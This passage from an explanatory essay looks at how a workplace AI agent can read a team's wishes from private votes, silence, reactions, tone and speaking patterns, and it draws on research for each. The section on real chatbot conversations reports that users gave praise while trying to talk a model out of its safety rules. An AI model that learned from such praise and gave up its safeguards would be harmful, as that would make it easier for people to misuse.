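A private vote avoids much of this. If all six people truthfully give the agent their first choice, the written note gets four votes and the daily call gets two. The agent learns what Lena and Omar want, and Tom's vote corrects the impression his thumbs-up gave. Lying wouldn't help anyone here, since neither Mara nor Deniz could change the winner by switching to the weekly call.

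But the result may expose the people who voted for the note. Mara knows she voted for the call and can be fairly sure Deniz did too. If any of the other four had joined them, the call would have had at least three votes, and the note could not have won outright. So even if the agent announces only the winner, Mara can work out that Tom didn't vote for the proposal he had publicly supported.

Ratings would hide Tom's preference better if the agent collected them privately, added them up and announced only the winner. The note would still beat the call by 37 to 36 even if Tom had rated the call 9 and the note 4, so Mara couldn't infer his preference from the result. But people can exaggerate their ratings, and the team would have to agree beforehand to choose the option with the highest total.

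Passing on a private objection anonymously can also backfire. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in groups of four, each with three seniors and one junior assigned at random. In some discussions, the junior could privately send an objection to an AI system, which reworded it and posted it as its own. The system also posted counterarguments it had written itself, so the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from the junior. Juniors took part more, but felt less safe and less satisfied.

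*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a position paper based on the same comparison, argues that designers confuse anonymity with authenticity and should let people keep ownership of what they express. That is a plausible explanation, since a junior who sees the system present their objection can neither defend it nor take credit for it. When the system posted only its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and satisfaction improved. An earlier experiment with 48 people, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), likewise found that AI counterarguments increased satisfaction, particularly among juniors. The agent could therefore argue for written notes itself, without suggesting that anyone on the team had asked it to.

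Private votes also conflict with openness. The Apache guide says that off-list or private votes should never happen, because everyone should be able to see how the community makes decisions, though Apache does use a private list for personnel votes. If only the agent sees the votes, the team has to trust its count. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent serving several people may know more than any one of them and must decide what it may reveal to whom. In a product like Claude Tag, where any member can ask to see the channel's notes, the agent would have to keep individual votes out of those notes. Before people vote, it should also tell them who will be able to see their answers, including administrators.

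An open poll is simpler and easier to check than a private vote, and it suits questions people have little fear of answering, such as how long a summary should be. A private vote makes more sense when someone senior has already taken a side.

### When a question is worth asking

Even a well-designed question interrupts six people, and an agent that asks about everything will soon get careless answers or none. The agent therefore needs a threshold. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes one based on decision theory:

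**net value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking**

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a net value above zero. Suppose the agent would otherwise set up the daily call, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the written note's total rating would be 13 points higher. A reliable answer is worth 0.3 × 13 = 3.9 points on average. If replying is a half-point burden for each of the six people, the total burden is 3 points and the agent should ask. If the difference were only 2 points, as it might be for a choice about bullet points in a summary, the answer would be worth 0.6 points and the agent should choose without asking.

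How much a question delays other work depends on what else people and the agent have to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats a person's attention as limited and shared among several tasks. An agent that searches for an answer itself leaves people free to help with other tasks, and when it does ask, it can work on something else until they reply. An agent in a channel could therefore check old threads first and collect small questions into one message.

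How easily people can undo a mistake also matters. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting, including what it would learn from later corrections. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly one-fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. When users could correct it easily, it often calculated that asking first would add nothing. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt in this way and asked less as they spent more effort on reasoning.

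Many Apache projects make a similar distinction. According to *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* (bimargulies, 2010), they use lazy consensus for routine, reversible decisions and hold a formal vote on important ones that are hard to reverse. Some developers make routine changes without waiting and undo them if somebody objects.

A team's agent should be careful with this reasoning because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it with one simulated user at a time, who corrected the assistant when it was wrong. Deleting a daily call from six calendars takes a moment, but first somebody has to tell Mara that they don't want it. If Lena and Omar won't do that, the call is hard to reverse in practice, and the agent's choice will look correct because nobody complains. When the agent estimates how hard a mistake would be to correct, it should include how hard it would be for someone to ask for the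 correction.

By that standard, the agent can choose the format of its summaries, mention that it did so, and change it when anyone asks. It should ask about the daily call before setting it up, since the call would take up everyone's time and the people who dislike it most are unlikely to complain. It could first ask Mara whether she is willing to let a vote decide or only wants to know what the team thinks, and then tell the others which it is.

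## What silence, reactions and tone reveal about a person's wishes

An agent can't ask about everything, so it will settle many small matters from the cues people happen to give. Even an agent that only follows Mara has to work out whether her thumbs-up was a decision. It has to be able to interpret one person's cues, or the lack of them, as with Lena, before it can weigh one colleague against another.

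### Reading silence with Bayes' rule

Suppose the agent posts a proposal and Lena doesn't respond. If it initially thinks she is as likely to approve as to object, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

**P(approves | silent) = P(silent | approves) / [P(silent | approves) + P(silent | objects)]**

Here P(silent | approves) is the probability that Lena would stay silent if she approved, and P(silent | objects) is the probability that she would stay silent if she objected. The answer depends entirely on these two figures:

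| Silent if they approve | Silent if they object | Probability that a silent person approves |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 0.73 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.33 |

In the first row, people speak up mainly to complain, so silence is fairly good evidence of approval. In the second, silence isn't evidence either way. In the third, people usually voice praise and keep objections to themselves, so a silent person is more likely to have an objection.

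Response propensity is the probability that a person with a given opinion shows it, which is 100% minus the figures in the table. It varies from person to person. Deniz comments on almost everything he likes. If he stays silent about 10% of the proposals he likes and 60% of those he dislikes, his silence lowers the probability that he approves from 0.50 to 0.14. The agent learns least from the silence of people who rarely respond. Lena hardly ever posts. If she would stay silent 99% of the time when she approves and 95% of the time when she objects, her silence raises the probability that she approves from 0.50 to only 0.51.

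The result also depends on the agent's starting belief. If the agent has reason to think only three in ten people like daily calls, silence in the first row gives a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.73.

Lena may also have missed the message. Suppose the agent initially considers it equally likely that she approves, objects or hasn't read it, and uses the figures in the third row for the first two cases. Given her silence, the probability is then 0.45 that she hasn't read it, 0.36 that she objects and 0.18 that she approves.

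The arithmetic is easy, but the agent needs estimates of how likely people are to respond. It could try to learn these for each person or rely on research about silence at work.

### Learning what one person's silence means

A program can sometimes learn what a particular person's silence means. In an experiment from *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), volunteers taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. Every two seconds, a rat appeared at one of 12 positions and the dog ran in one of four directions. The volunteer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

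The researchers assumed that a person first judges whether the dog's move was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The person then does nothing with probability μ⁺ if the move seemed right, or μ⁻ if it seemed wrong. This gives

**P(silent | right move) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻**

**P(silent | wrong move) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻**

If a trainer misjudges 10% of a dog's moves, and stays silent after 10% of the moves that seem right and 90% of those that seem wrong, the trainer will be silent after 18% of right moves and 82% of wrong ones. Silence is then a strong sign that the dog went the wrong way. But if the trainer punishes mistakes and ignores successes, silence is a sign that the dog went the right way.

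People do differ in when they stay silent. A longer account of the work, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), classifies 227 training sessions with volunteers. In 125 of them, people mostly rewarded right moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, in six they mostly punished, and in three they rarely responded. The researchers had recruited some volunteers from dog-training communities, where rewarding without punishing is common. When the researchers gave the same task to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, people usually responded to both right and wrong moves in about 86% of sessions across three studies. An agent that learned about silence from the dog trainers would therefore have misread most of the paid workers.

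The first version of the program assumed that people respond equally often to right and wrong moves, so it ignored silence. Even without that information, it learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that treated rewards and punishments as scores of +1 and −1.

A second study did test that. The improved program looked for situations in which a person's rewards and punishments had already made the right move clear, then checked how often that person stayed silent after right and wrong moves. It learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that ignored silence. Only 26 people completed at least one session, but the difference was statistically significant.

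The method needs cases where the agent already knows what the person thinks. Lena has never given the agent an explicit response, so it has nothing to compare her silence with. Private votes could help. If she votes against several proposals after saying nothing about them in the channel, the agent will learn not to count her silence as approval. Until then it should treat her silence as uninformative, because a wrong assumption can do more harm than no assumption. As Loftin and colleagues point out, a program that assumes mistakes will be punished will take silence as praise, even from someone who withholds rewards to signal mistakes.

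How people give feedback can also change with the agent's behavior. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that whether people reward or punish a decision depends partly on how the learner is behaving at the time. Priya might praise the agent's first good summary and say nothing about the twentieth. If the agent had learned in the first week that Priya praises what she likes, it would later mistake her silence for disappointment.

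The volunteers were also trying to teach the dog and had no reason to fear its reaction. Lena isn't trying to teach the agent, and Mara can read whatever Lena posts.

### Why employees keep quiet

Employee silence means withholding a concern or opinion at work that one could have voiced. It doesn't include having nothing to say. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), the researchers interviewed 40 full-time employees from a range of industries. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. The interviewees gave these reasons for silence, and most gave more than one:

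| Reason | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| An organization that wasn't open to upward communication | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| A feeling that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
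| Concern about upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive or unapproachable supervisor | 20% |

These are mostly reasons to hide an objection. Few people who like the boss's idea worry that colleagues will call them a troublemaker for saying so. Objectors at work therefore probably stay silent more often than the 30% in the first row of the earlier table, which makes silence weaker evidence of approval.

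It is hard to know how much weaker. The 85% of interviewees who had withheld a concern would include someone who kept quiet once in four years, so the figure doesn't show what share of their concerns employees withhold. The interviewees were also part-time MBA students who had volunteered for a study about speaking up. An agent can't take its response propensities from this research, but it has good reason to doubt that silence means consent.

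Silence also depends on the topic. Interviewees most often avoided discussing the performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), but 35% had kept quiet about how the organization worked or could improve, and 22.5% about disagreements with policies or decisions. Whether to hold a daily call falls under the last two topics. It is a fairly harmless subject, but less so once Mara has proposed the call.

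Rank affects whether people speak up, partly because it changes what they expect to happen if they do. Milliken and colleagues suggest that young, inexperienced or low-ranking employees see bad consequences as more likely and doubt that anyone will take them seriously. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* summarizes three later studies, a laboratory experiment and two surveys, which found that people who feel they have little power are more likely to withhold concerns. The effect was much smaller when they thought their supervisor was open to input. So Omar's silence could be better evidence of approval if Mara, his manager, welcomes criticism than if she resents it. The agent may not know which is true, and Omar's opinion of her matters more here than the agent's.

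Even managers often doubt that their companies want criticism. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

Fear only partly explains why people stay silent. Detert and Edmondson's *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) examined beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted, and interviews at a large corporation suggested that these beliefs discourage even suggestions meant to help the company. According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, the researchers found that people may feel no intense fear, only "a sense of inappropriateness". *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a post on the blog From the pages, lists the five beliefs they identified. People assume that the boss identifies with the practice they want to criticize, that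 they need solid data or a solution before speaking, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head, that they shouldn't embarrass the boss, and that speaking up will hurt their careers.

Several of these beliefs could keep Tom quiet about the daily call even if Mara would happily drop it. She proposed it, so he may expect her to take an objection personally. He has no figures on how much time it would waste. If he objects in the main channel, he contradicts her in front of the whole team. The agent mostly sees public messages, where the belief about embarrassing the boss applies most.

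Some people also stay silent because they don't expect an answer to make any difference. *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, an article from SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, cites evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. The reason for the silence affects how an agent can find out more. A private vote can reassure someone who is afraid of Mara's reaction, but it won't interest someone who thinks she has already decided, unless she has promised to follow the result.

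The agent can't assume that people who talk a lot hold nothing back. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021) reports a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which speaking up and withholding concerns had a correlation of only −0.15, so people who speak up more withhold only slightly less. Speaking up depended more on whether people thought they could have an impact, while silence depended more on psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without being punished or humiliated. Priya asked for a written note twice, but she may still have kept quiet about how badly the last daily call went.

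Silence may also be a sign that someone is struggling. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, which combined 84 studies with 34,975 participants, found that people who held back more and spoke up less tended to be more burned out. The correlation was moderate, at 0.36, and doesn't show which causes the other. Still, it gives an agent another reason not to assume that a quiet colleague is content.

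One might hope that the agent's mistakes about individuals would cancel out across the team. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argue that withholding is often a collective phenomenon, which forces within an organization produce and colleagues reinforce as they make sense of their situation together. The interviews three years later fit this view. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. If Lena is silent because she has watched Mara dismiss complaints, Omar has probably watched too. An agent that misreads one of them will tend to misread both in the same direction, and adding more silent people won't correct the error. (Their shared silence can also produce the pluralistic ignorance described earlier.)

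This research mostly concerns upward communication. According to Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a 2022 review of 158 papers defined voice as informal upward communication intended to bring about improvement or change, which excludes remarks made only to peers. The research fits Tom's reluctance to oppose Mara's proposal, but it is less useful for explaining why nobody responds when the agent asks whether its summaries should use bullet points. The most likely explanation for that silence may be that nobody cares.

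### Polite thanks for failed work

A reaction raises the same difficulty as silence. Tom's thumbs-up is evidence that he likes the daily call only if he would be less likely to give one to a proposal he disliked. Suppose he gives a thumbs-up to 90% of Mara's proposals that he likes and 70% of those he doesn't. If the probability that he likes the call was 0.5 beforehand, his thumbs-up raises it to only 0.56. If Priya gives a thumbs-up to 60% of the proposals she likes and 5% of the others, hers raises the probability that she likes the call from 0.5 to 0.92.

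Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a system learns from reactions and mistakes politeness for approval. Small language models did 30 tasks a day for a simulated user, and each night the system trained them further on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study included 127 of these runs, lasting from 14 days to a year. Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online store, where the model had to find and buy what the user asked for. The model was scored out of 100 on 50 tasks it never trained on, and its score began at around 13.

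The choice of judge made a large difference. When the system used the true outcome of each purchase, the average score rose to 63 by day 14 and stayed near there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 after a week, then fell to 27 by day 14. Letting the model also see the user's words didn't help, and the score ended at 23. Five more runs of this last kind lasted a year and ended with an average score of 5. None of the four designs tried for the trainable part of the model stopped the decline.

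Kongsilp therefore added a separate model to read the user's reactions. It saw the request, the user's next move and the user's words, but never the work itself. It classified each reaction as a yes, a no or unclear, and the system learned nothing from unclear ones. The reader went through three versions:

| Version | Simulated user | Scores of the five runs on day 14 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
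| First | Reacts plainly to the outcome | Four at 34–59, one at 6 | 39.7 |
| Second | Often polite or vague | Two at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 | 22.5 |
| Third | Often polite or vague | Four at 53–60, one at 0 | 45.1 |

Three runs collapsed with the second version, all after the first night. In each, the reader had counted one to three cases where the shopper politely gave up as successes. In one case, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this its top score with 92% confidence, and the system trained the model on the failed attempt.

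A few bad examples could do this much damage partly because the task was narrow. In WebShop, a model learned almost nothing except to finish the purchase. It bought something in 19% of the test tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes. Collapsed models had mostly stopped buying. A night's training might also include only a handful of examples, so one failure had a large effect. Across all three versions, seven of the 20 runs learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below.

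The third version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for trying didn't count as clear verdicts. On 2,622 recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also missed more real approval, recognizing 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. The comparison makes the third version look somewhat better than it is, because its guidelines included an example almost identical to the give-up that had caused trouble before.

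Because of this caution, the four surviving runs learned from only about two attempts a day, while runs that used the true outcome learned from 20 or 21. The four runs' scores fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined. Having so few lessons is one possible cause, but some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

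The last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. The reader correctly recognized that customers were thanking the agent, and their thanks seemed sincere. But the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations the reader accepted. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked it even though it hadn't completed the task.

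The larger of the two models tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23% of tasks completed to 4% after 30 days of learning from customers' reactions. When it learned from true outcomes instead, it still fell from 23% to 13%, possibly because most of its successes involved airline bookings and it got worse at other work. The harm from learning from reactions is clearest on airline tasks, where success fell from 25% to 2%, compared with a rise from 28% to 35% with true outcomes. Each condition had only three runs.

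The pattern also held across 97 two-week runs in WebShop, where runs with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from.

Kongsilp recommends trusting a person's verdict only when that person could check the result. This also applies to a workplace agent that keeps notes but doesn't retrain itself every night. Mara may thank the agent for a summary of a long thread without knowing that it left out Priya's objection. Her thanks are evidence that she liked what she read, but they can't show that the summary was accurate.

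The other recommendation is to learn nothing from an unclear reaction. An agent following it wouldn't record Tom as a supporter of the daily call. But people differ in how often they react clearly, which is a bigger problem in a team than it was with one simulated shopper. If the agent discards every polite or vague cue, most of what remains may come from Deniz.

### Feedback in real conversations

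The shoppers and customers in those experiments were simulated, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied implicit feedback from real people in two large collections of chatbot conversations. They labeled every user message after the first in about 100 conversations. Feedback was common, especially later in a conversation, but mostly negative. People rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something missing, and rarely praised an answer. Silence after an answer might therefore suggest mild approval, but it could also mean that the person gave up.

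When GPT-4o-mini labeled entire conversations, it found only about 36% of the messages that contained this feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models would probably do better, but even human annotators sometimes labeled the same message differently, though they agreed substantially overall.

Praise was also a poor guide to quality because users tended to give it when the model answered inappropriate requests it might have refused. Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they inspected the requests that led to praise, which were slightly more toxic than average. In one of the collections, many users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise as encouragement. Their feedback was sincere, but training a model to earn more of it might make the model easier to misuse.

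Complaints contain more usable information, because they often explain what was wrong. The researchers had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once without it. On one collection, a scoring model that could see the complaint rated the version written with it higher in only 48% of comparisons. Training on the content of complaints improved results on short questions that people had designed for testing, but not on longer, more complex ones.

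As in the shopping experiments, each of these conversations had one user, and every reaction was addressed to the model. In a channel, the agent must also work out who a reaction is for. If the agent posts Priya's draft and Omar replies "nice, thanks", he may be thanking Priya. He also knows she will read his reply, which gives him a reason to be polite that someone alone with a chatbot doesn't have.

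### Tone in faces, voices and text

People often try to judge what a colleague wants from their expression and tone. A frown on a video call, a flat voice, or a remark like "Another call, great" all seem to show displeasure.

Facial expressions are less reliable evidence than they seem. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, examined how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion and how often they make it for other reasons. Bayes' rule requires the same two quantities for interpreting silence. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they are often angry without scowling, and they also scowl when concentrating or confused. Expressions also vary with culture and situation. The review concluded that nobody can confidently infer a person's emotion from facial movements alone.

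An agent in a text channel can't see faces, and tone is hard to read in writing. To train a model to read reactions, Kongsilp had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write thousands of reactions of particular kinds and then label them. It labeled about half of the sarcastic reactions and half of the politely unhappy ones as approval. Some of these reactions may have been poor examples of sarcasm, so the problem could lie in the writing, the labeling or both. The most capable current models may do better. Still, an agent that read a sarcastic "another call, great" and saved "the team is happy with calls" would be making the same kind of mistake.

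A transcript of a call omits the speaker's pitch and timing, so an agent that analyzed the recording would have more evidence. It would still need to know how Tom normally sounds. A flat voice might mean that he dislikes the call or that he slept badly.

An agent that correctly identifies an emotion still needs to know what caused it. If Omar sounds irritated when the daily call comes up, he could be annoyed by the call, by Mara's timing or by a bug he has been working on all morning. Only annoyance at the call would be a reason for him to prefer a written note.

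### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and also covers selling AI systems for this use.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data. The prohibition itself doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 limit it in the same way. Biometric data come from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. They include facial movements, voice and typing rhythm, but not the meaning of what someone writes. The guidelines don't bind courts, which could interpret the prohibition differently.

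The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, list satisfaction among the emotions, along with anger, sadness and amusement. They exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition. So a company in the EU can't have an agent listen to the daily call and estimate Tom's satisfaction with it from his voice. Under the Commission's interpretation, the same agent could read Tom's messages and infer that he is unhappy, although data protection law would still apply to any note it kept about him. It could also transcribe the call and record that he asked for a written note, since he stated that request and the agent doesn't have to guess how he feels.

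## How talkative and senior colleagues come to count for more

An agent could read every cue in the channel correctly and still misjudge the team, because some people give far more cues than others. In the invented team, the daily call (A) leads the written note (B) by 13 cues to 2, even though four of the six people like the note best. Deniz alone supplies 60% of the cues.

The gap has three causes. Deniz makes the same point nine times. Tom defers to Mara, giving her proposal a thumbs-up although he likes the call least of anyone. Lena and Omar give no cues at all.

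Suppose the agent could somehow correct each of these. For repetition, it would count each person once. For deference, it would count Tom's thumbs-up as support for the note. For missing voices, it would add one cue from Lena and one from Omar, both supporting the note.

| What the agent corrects | For A | For B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 2 |
| Repetition | 3 | 1 |
| Deference | 12 | 3 |
| Missing voices | 13 | 4 |
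| Repetition and deference | 2 | 2 |
| Repetition and missing voices | 3 | 3 |
| Deference and missing voices | 12 | 5 |
| All three | 2 | 4 |

The note comes out ahead only if the agent makes all three corrections. Counting people instead of cues is the easiest, because the agent only needs to know who posted what, but on its own it leaves the call ahead. Even if the agent ignored Deniz altogether, the call would still lead by 4 cues to 2. To correct for Tom, Lena and Omar, the agent would need information that isn't in the channel.

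### One opinion heard several times

People also mistake repetition for wide support, even when they know that one person is doing all the talking. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) showed this in six experiments in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*. In the first, 177 students read comments from a discussion among five New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. Some students read one comment in favor. Others read three, either from three different homeowners or all from the same one. The students then estimated what the group and the state's homeowners thought.

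| What students read | Estimated support in the group (1 to 7) | Estimated share of all homeowners in favor |
|---|---|---|
| One comment from one person | 4.66 | 57% |
| Three comments from one person | 5.43 | 66% |
| Three comments from three people | 6.22 | 72% |

When Jim repeated himself, students' estimate of the share of homeowners in favor rose about 59% as much as when three people spoke. Weaver and colleagues report that one person's repetition was on average 90% as influential as three separate speakers, but they compared the estimates themselves, which include the support students would have assumed after a single comment.

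The result held among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken, so confusion about who said what doesn't explain it. The effect also doesn't depend on people believing that Jim had a reason for repeating himself. In another experiment, 305 students read an email from a member of a fictitious political party. Some saw the email three times on the same page, apparently because of a software quirk. They estimated support for the writer's position at 44%, compared with 38% among students who saw it once. Weaver and colleagues conclude that repetition makes an opinion feel familiar, and that people take familiarity as a sign that many others share it.

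In one experiment, which is close to the agent's situation, sixty students read comments by employees of the music company Napster about whether to hire a chief executive from outside. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be, as consultants, to recommend an outside hire. The average was 3.45 after one comment and 4.55 after three, whether the three came from one employee or from three. With only about 20 students in each condition, this doesn't show that three comments from one employee have the same effect as one comment from each of three employees, but hearing from one employee three times clearly affected the students' advice.

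Knowing a group's views helps people discount one member's repetition, but only for a while. Princeton students knew that most of their fellow students opposed setting up professional schools, such as a law school. One student's repeated arguments in favor didn't raise their estimate of support when they answered immediately, but repetition raised it from 3.55 to 4.37 on a 7-point scale when they first spent about five minutes on an unrelated article. Apparently, the opinion still felt familiar after the delay, but the students no longer took its source into account.

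Something similar could happen to Mara. Right after a discussion, she will remember that Deniz did most of the talking. A week later, she may remember only that people keep asking for a daily call, and tell the agent so. Deniz's repeated request then reaches the agent again, through someone who seems to be reporting on the whole team. The effect may be weaker among six close colleagues than among students guessing about strangers.

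A language model with the whole thread in its context can check who wrote each message, and if an agent counts each person once, colleagues don't count for more just by repeating themselves. Repetition becomes a problem again when the thread is no longer in context and the agent has only its notes.

### Speaking time, dominance and apparent competence

Talking a lot also changes what colleagues think of the speaker. Leader emergence is the process by which a group comes to see someone as a leader without anybody appointing them. According to the "babble hypothesis", who emerges as a leader depends only on how much people speak, regardless of the quality of what they say.

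People who talk more in a group are clearly more likely to emerge as its leader, but this correlation doesn't show that talking is the cause. Intelligent or outgoing people might both talk more and lead better, and groups may direct more questions to people they already respect. In *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) therefore accounted for intelligence, personality and gender, and used a statistical method to allow for other influences on speaking time. They still found that speaking time had a direct effect on who emerged as leader. This is good evidence that the quantity of speech matters, although it doesn't rule out that quality matters too.

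A later experiment involved 38 teams with more than 190 members in total, according to Silicon Canals, and had them complete a simulated climb of Mount Everest. People who spoke more again looked more like leaders, and LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) reports no significant difference between men and women.

Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff studied a related effect in 2009, asking why groups think dominant people are competent. In one of their two studies, which PsyBlog describes, groups competed with other groups on math problems while the researchers filmed them. Math problems have right answers, so the researchers could compare a person's reputation with their ability. According to Anderson's summary, quoted in Management-Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, the most dominant quarter of participants gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36% of the time, although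 the two quarters were equally competent.

Judging by these figures, an agent could go wrong in two ways. If it credits people for every correct answer in the transcript, a dominant person will get about 1.75 times as much credit as an equally able colleague who says less. The agent could avoid this by judging each person on the share of their answers that were right. Bias in how colleagues respond is harder to correct for. If the team overrates Deniz, it may send him more questions, thumbs-ups and thanks, and an agent that uses those responses to judge whose advice is good will overrate him too.

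Both lines of research mostly concern temporary groups with a short task. A team that has worked together for years has had time to learn whose advice usually proves right. But seniority isn't a fully independent sign of ability, because some people may have become senior partly by talking like leaders.

### When agreement comes from deference

Deference affects people's wording as well as which side they take. *Echoes of Power* (2012), by Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lillian Lee and colleagues, measured how much people echoed each other's use of function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, in discussions between Wikipedia editors and arguments before the US Supreme Court. People with less power echoed those with more. Lawyers echoed the justices more than the justices echoed them, and editors echoed administrators more than they echoed other editors.

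Few people choose their articles and prepositions deliberately, so this kind of deference probably isn't a calculated attempt to please. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence of agreement. If Tom's reply sounds like Mara's proposal, that may reflect her seniority more than his opinion. An agent could compare how Tom writes to Mara with how he writes to Priya, but the study's results are averages over many conversations, and a single "sounds good" or thumbs-up is too short for that comparison.

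Deference also leads the agent to count the same opinion more than once. Tom gave a thumbs-up because Mara proposed the call, so his reaction adds little to what her own cues already show. If the agent also gives Mara extra weight because she is the head of the team, it counts her opinion three times, through her own cues, the extra weight, and Tom. Doubling only Mara's weight changes the count by person from 3–1 to 4–1, and only Deniz's part of that 4 is independent of Mara.

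Speaking order makes this worse. If Priya had posted her suggestion before Mara proposed the call, Tom might have given Priya the thumbs-up. So the agent should give more weight to what people said before someone senior took a side than to what they said afterward.

### Whom a summary leaves out

An agent in a busy channel usually works from summaries rather than the full record, and summaries can favor some speakers over others. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested this on 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in the European Parliament. Five language models summarized each debate. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's argument from the summary alone, and the researchers scored how closely the reconstruction matched the original speech. The score drops if a summary leaves a speaker out or credits their argument to someone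 else.

Speakers in the middle of a debate generally did worst. The two Claude models favored people who spoke early, while the two smallest models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favored those who spoke near the end and often left out people in the middle entirely. GPT-5 had the least bias. Based on the equations the researchers fitted to their results, Claude Sonnet 4 would score about 0.46 for the first speaker and 0.17 for one in the middle, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5 the scores would be about 0.50 and 0.42.

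Cunningham and colleagues told the models to give equal attention to all speakers, but this didn't significantly reduce speaking-order bias in any of them. By their figures, GPT-5's summaries represented speakers less accurately with the instruction than without it.

Changing the procedure worked better. In the most effective version, the model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the argument and any proposal. It then combined the speeches heading by heading and wrote the final summary from the result. This reduced the bias in all five models. For Claude Sonnet 4, early speakers lost some accuracy and those in the middle gained some, and the equations give about 0.38 for the first speaker and 0.26 for one in the middle. A simpler version, which went straight from the separate summaries to the final one, helped much less.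 With Gemma 3 and Phi-4, it mostly benefited people who spoke last.

Other biases remained. The models, especially the Claude models, tended to represent speakers of languages other than English less accurately, and the new procedure didn't reliably help. Most of the models also covered left-of-center parties more fully than other parties. Both biases could matter in a workplace, for instance in an international team where some people write in Polish.

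The study didn't test whether models favor people who talk more or hold higher rank. Its debates were also much longer than most workplace threads, with about 25 speeches each, and stronger models have come out since. Still, an agent catching up on a week of messages has a similar task. If Mara opened the discussion on Monday and Deniz posted last on Friday, the agent would be most likely to overlook Priya's message from Wednesday.

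For a team, the equivalent of the better procedure is to write one line for each member before writing anything about the team. This has an advantage that wasn't needed in the parliamentary study, which is that the agent would find it had nothing to write for Lena or Omar.

Claude Tag can stop following a busy channel until someone mentions it, so some messages never make it into a summary. The people who mention it most therefore help determine when it is following the channel, and it will probably see more of their conversations.

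### How one person's habit becomes a team rule

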